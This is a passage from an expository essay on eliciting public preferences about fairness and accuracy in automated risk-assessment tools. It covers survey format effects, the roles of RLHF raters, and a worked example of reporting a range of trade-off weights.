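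In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence with 777 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to one of four scenarios, in which an automated system assessed someone's risk for medical insurance, a job, a prison sentence or a mortgage. Participants then made trade-offs between properties such as fairness, accuracy, privacy and resistance to tampering. In one question about hiring, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that ignored hair colour but was highly inaccurate.

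Preferences depended heavily on the scenario. People were willing to accept some bias, loss of privacy or risk of tampering, depending on the stakes, the sensitivity of the information and the likely consequences. An agency should therefore not apply a trade-off weight from a survey about mortgages to prison sentences. A weight averaged across the scenarios might suit neither.

The design can't show which feature of a scenario mattered, because the sensitive information changed along with the setting, from mental health in the insurance scenario to criminal background in the hiring scenario. Each participant also saw only one scenario. Someone who saw both the prison and mortgage scenarios might decide that bias is equally bad in each, or might defend treating them differently. Asking people to compare the scenarios would show whether they endorse the difference.

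The format may also have affected the answers within each scenario. After a pilot, Bosri and colleagues removed the option to express no preference, which encouraged people to choose. Participants could skip any question, but some with no view may have picked an option instead. The hiring options describe bias and accuracy as separate properties, but participants tended to see an unfair result as an inaccurate one. Someone who thinks this way can't make sense of a system that strongly favours brunettes and is otherwise correct, so her answer doesn't reveal how she weighs bias against accuracy.

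It is sometimes unclear whether two versions of a question differ only in format or describe different situations. Bosri and colleagues used hair colour as a stand-in for bias, which may have made it easier to think about the trade-off calmly. But discrimination against brunettes has no history like that of racial discrimination, and people may care about bias partly because of that history. Researchers can test for this by telling respondents exactly what differs between two versions and asking whether it should matter. If respondents say it shouldn't, the researchers have found a format effect.

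### Who the answers are supposed to speak for

A developer who has measured a preference perfectly still has to decide how much to defer to it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

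How a question should be worded depends on the rater's role. "Which best fits company policy?" suits raters who stand in for the designers. Raters asked whether most people would find a response offensive serve as evidence about the community, while those asked whether a system should be able to produce it are making the decision themselves. A seemingly minor change of wording may therefore change the rater's role, and the two answers can differ without either being wrong.

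The role also affects what counts as a good answer. Designers who want raters to copy their judgment can check the answers against their own. When there is a fact to discover, they can sensibly check whether raters agree with each other. But Coyne points out that neither check suits a survey of public opinion, because people with different values should disagree and low agreement may be an accurate result.

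Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any, but thinks a random, representative group could if the organisation agrees to be bound by its decision. The choice of format then matters more, because an organisation that promises to follow the public's decision but chooses between the chart and the text after seeing the results is still making the decision itself.

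### Reporting a range and acting on what survives

The agency can avoid false precision by reporting the weight that each fair version produces. Suppose it chooses four versions before the survey begins. The table again fixes sensitivity to accuracy at 0.2 per point.

| Version | Chose tool 1 | One point of accuracy is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of people | 45% | 1.6 points of gap |
| Chart | 50% | 2.0 points of gap |
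| Table with a row for each attribute | 55% | 2.7 points of gap |
| Text | 60% | 4.1 points of gap |

Tool 1 is better than tool 2 if a point of accuracy is worth more than two points of gap. The four versions of the survey give different values for that trade-off, so the survey doesn't settle which tool is better. But suppose the agency could also buy a third tool, which is right in 89% of cases and has a 4-point gap. It is one point less accurate than tool 1 and its gap is six points smaller, so it is better than tool 1 if a point of accuracy is worth less than six points of gap. It is three points more accurate than tool 2 and its gap is two points larger, so it is better than tool 2 if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 0.7 points of gap. The values from all four versions fall between these limits, so the third tool ranks first in each, and the agency can choose it without deciding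 between the other two.

The range should also allow for sampling error. With 390 people per version, the true figure behind the 60% could easily be 65%, which would raise the highest weight to about 8.8 and put tool 1 ahead of the third tool. With 1,570 people per version, the highest plausible weight is about 5.5, and the ranking stays the same. The agency should also ask about the third tool directly and offer an "equal" option, because people who are unsure may pick a compromise if forced to choose.

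Researchers could widen or narrow the range by adding or dropping versions. Choosing the versions in advance and publishing all the results makes this harder. Researchers should exclude a version from the range only if it fails a test of understanding that they also set in advance.

An agency could also use a wide range as an excuse. If it already prefers tool 1, it could say that the public has no clear view and then choose tool 1. If the survey leaves a choice open, officials should give their own reasons in public and let others challenge them.

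They could also hand the decision to a randomly selected panel. Its members would see the chart and the text, hear from people whom each tool might wrongly refuse, and debate how much accuracy is worth. They may well form their preferences during the discussion, as Slovic would expect, but they would have both presentations in front of them and could publish their reasons with their decision.
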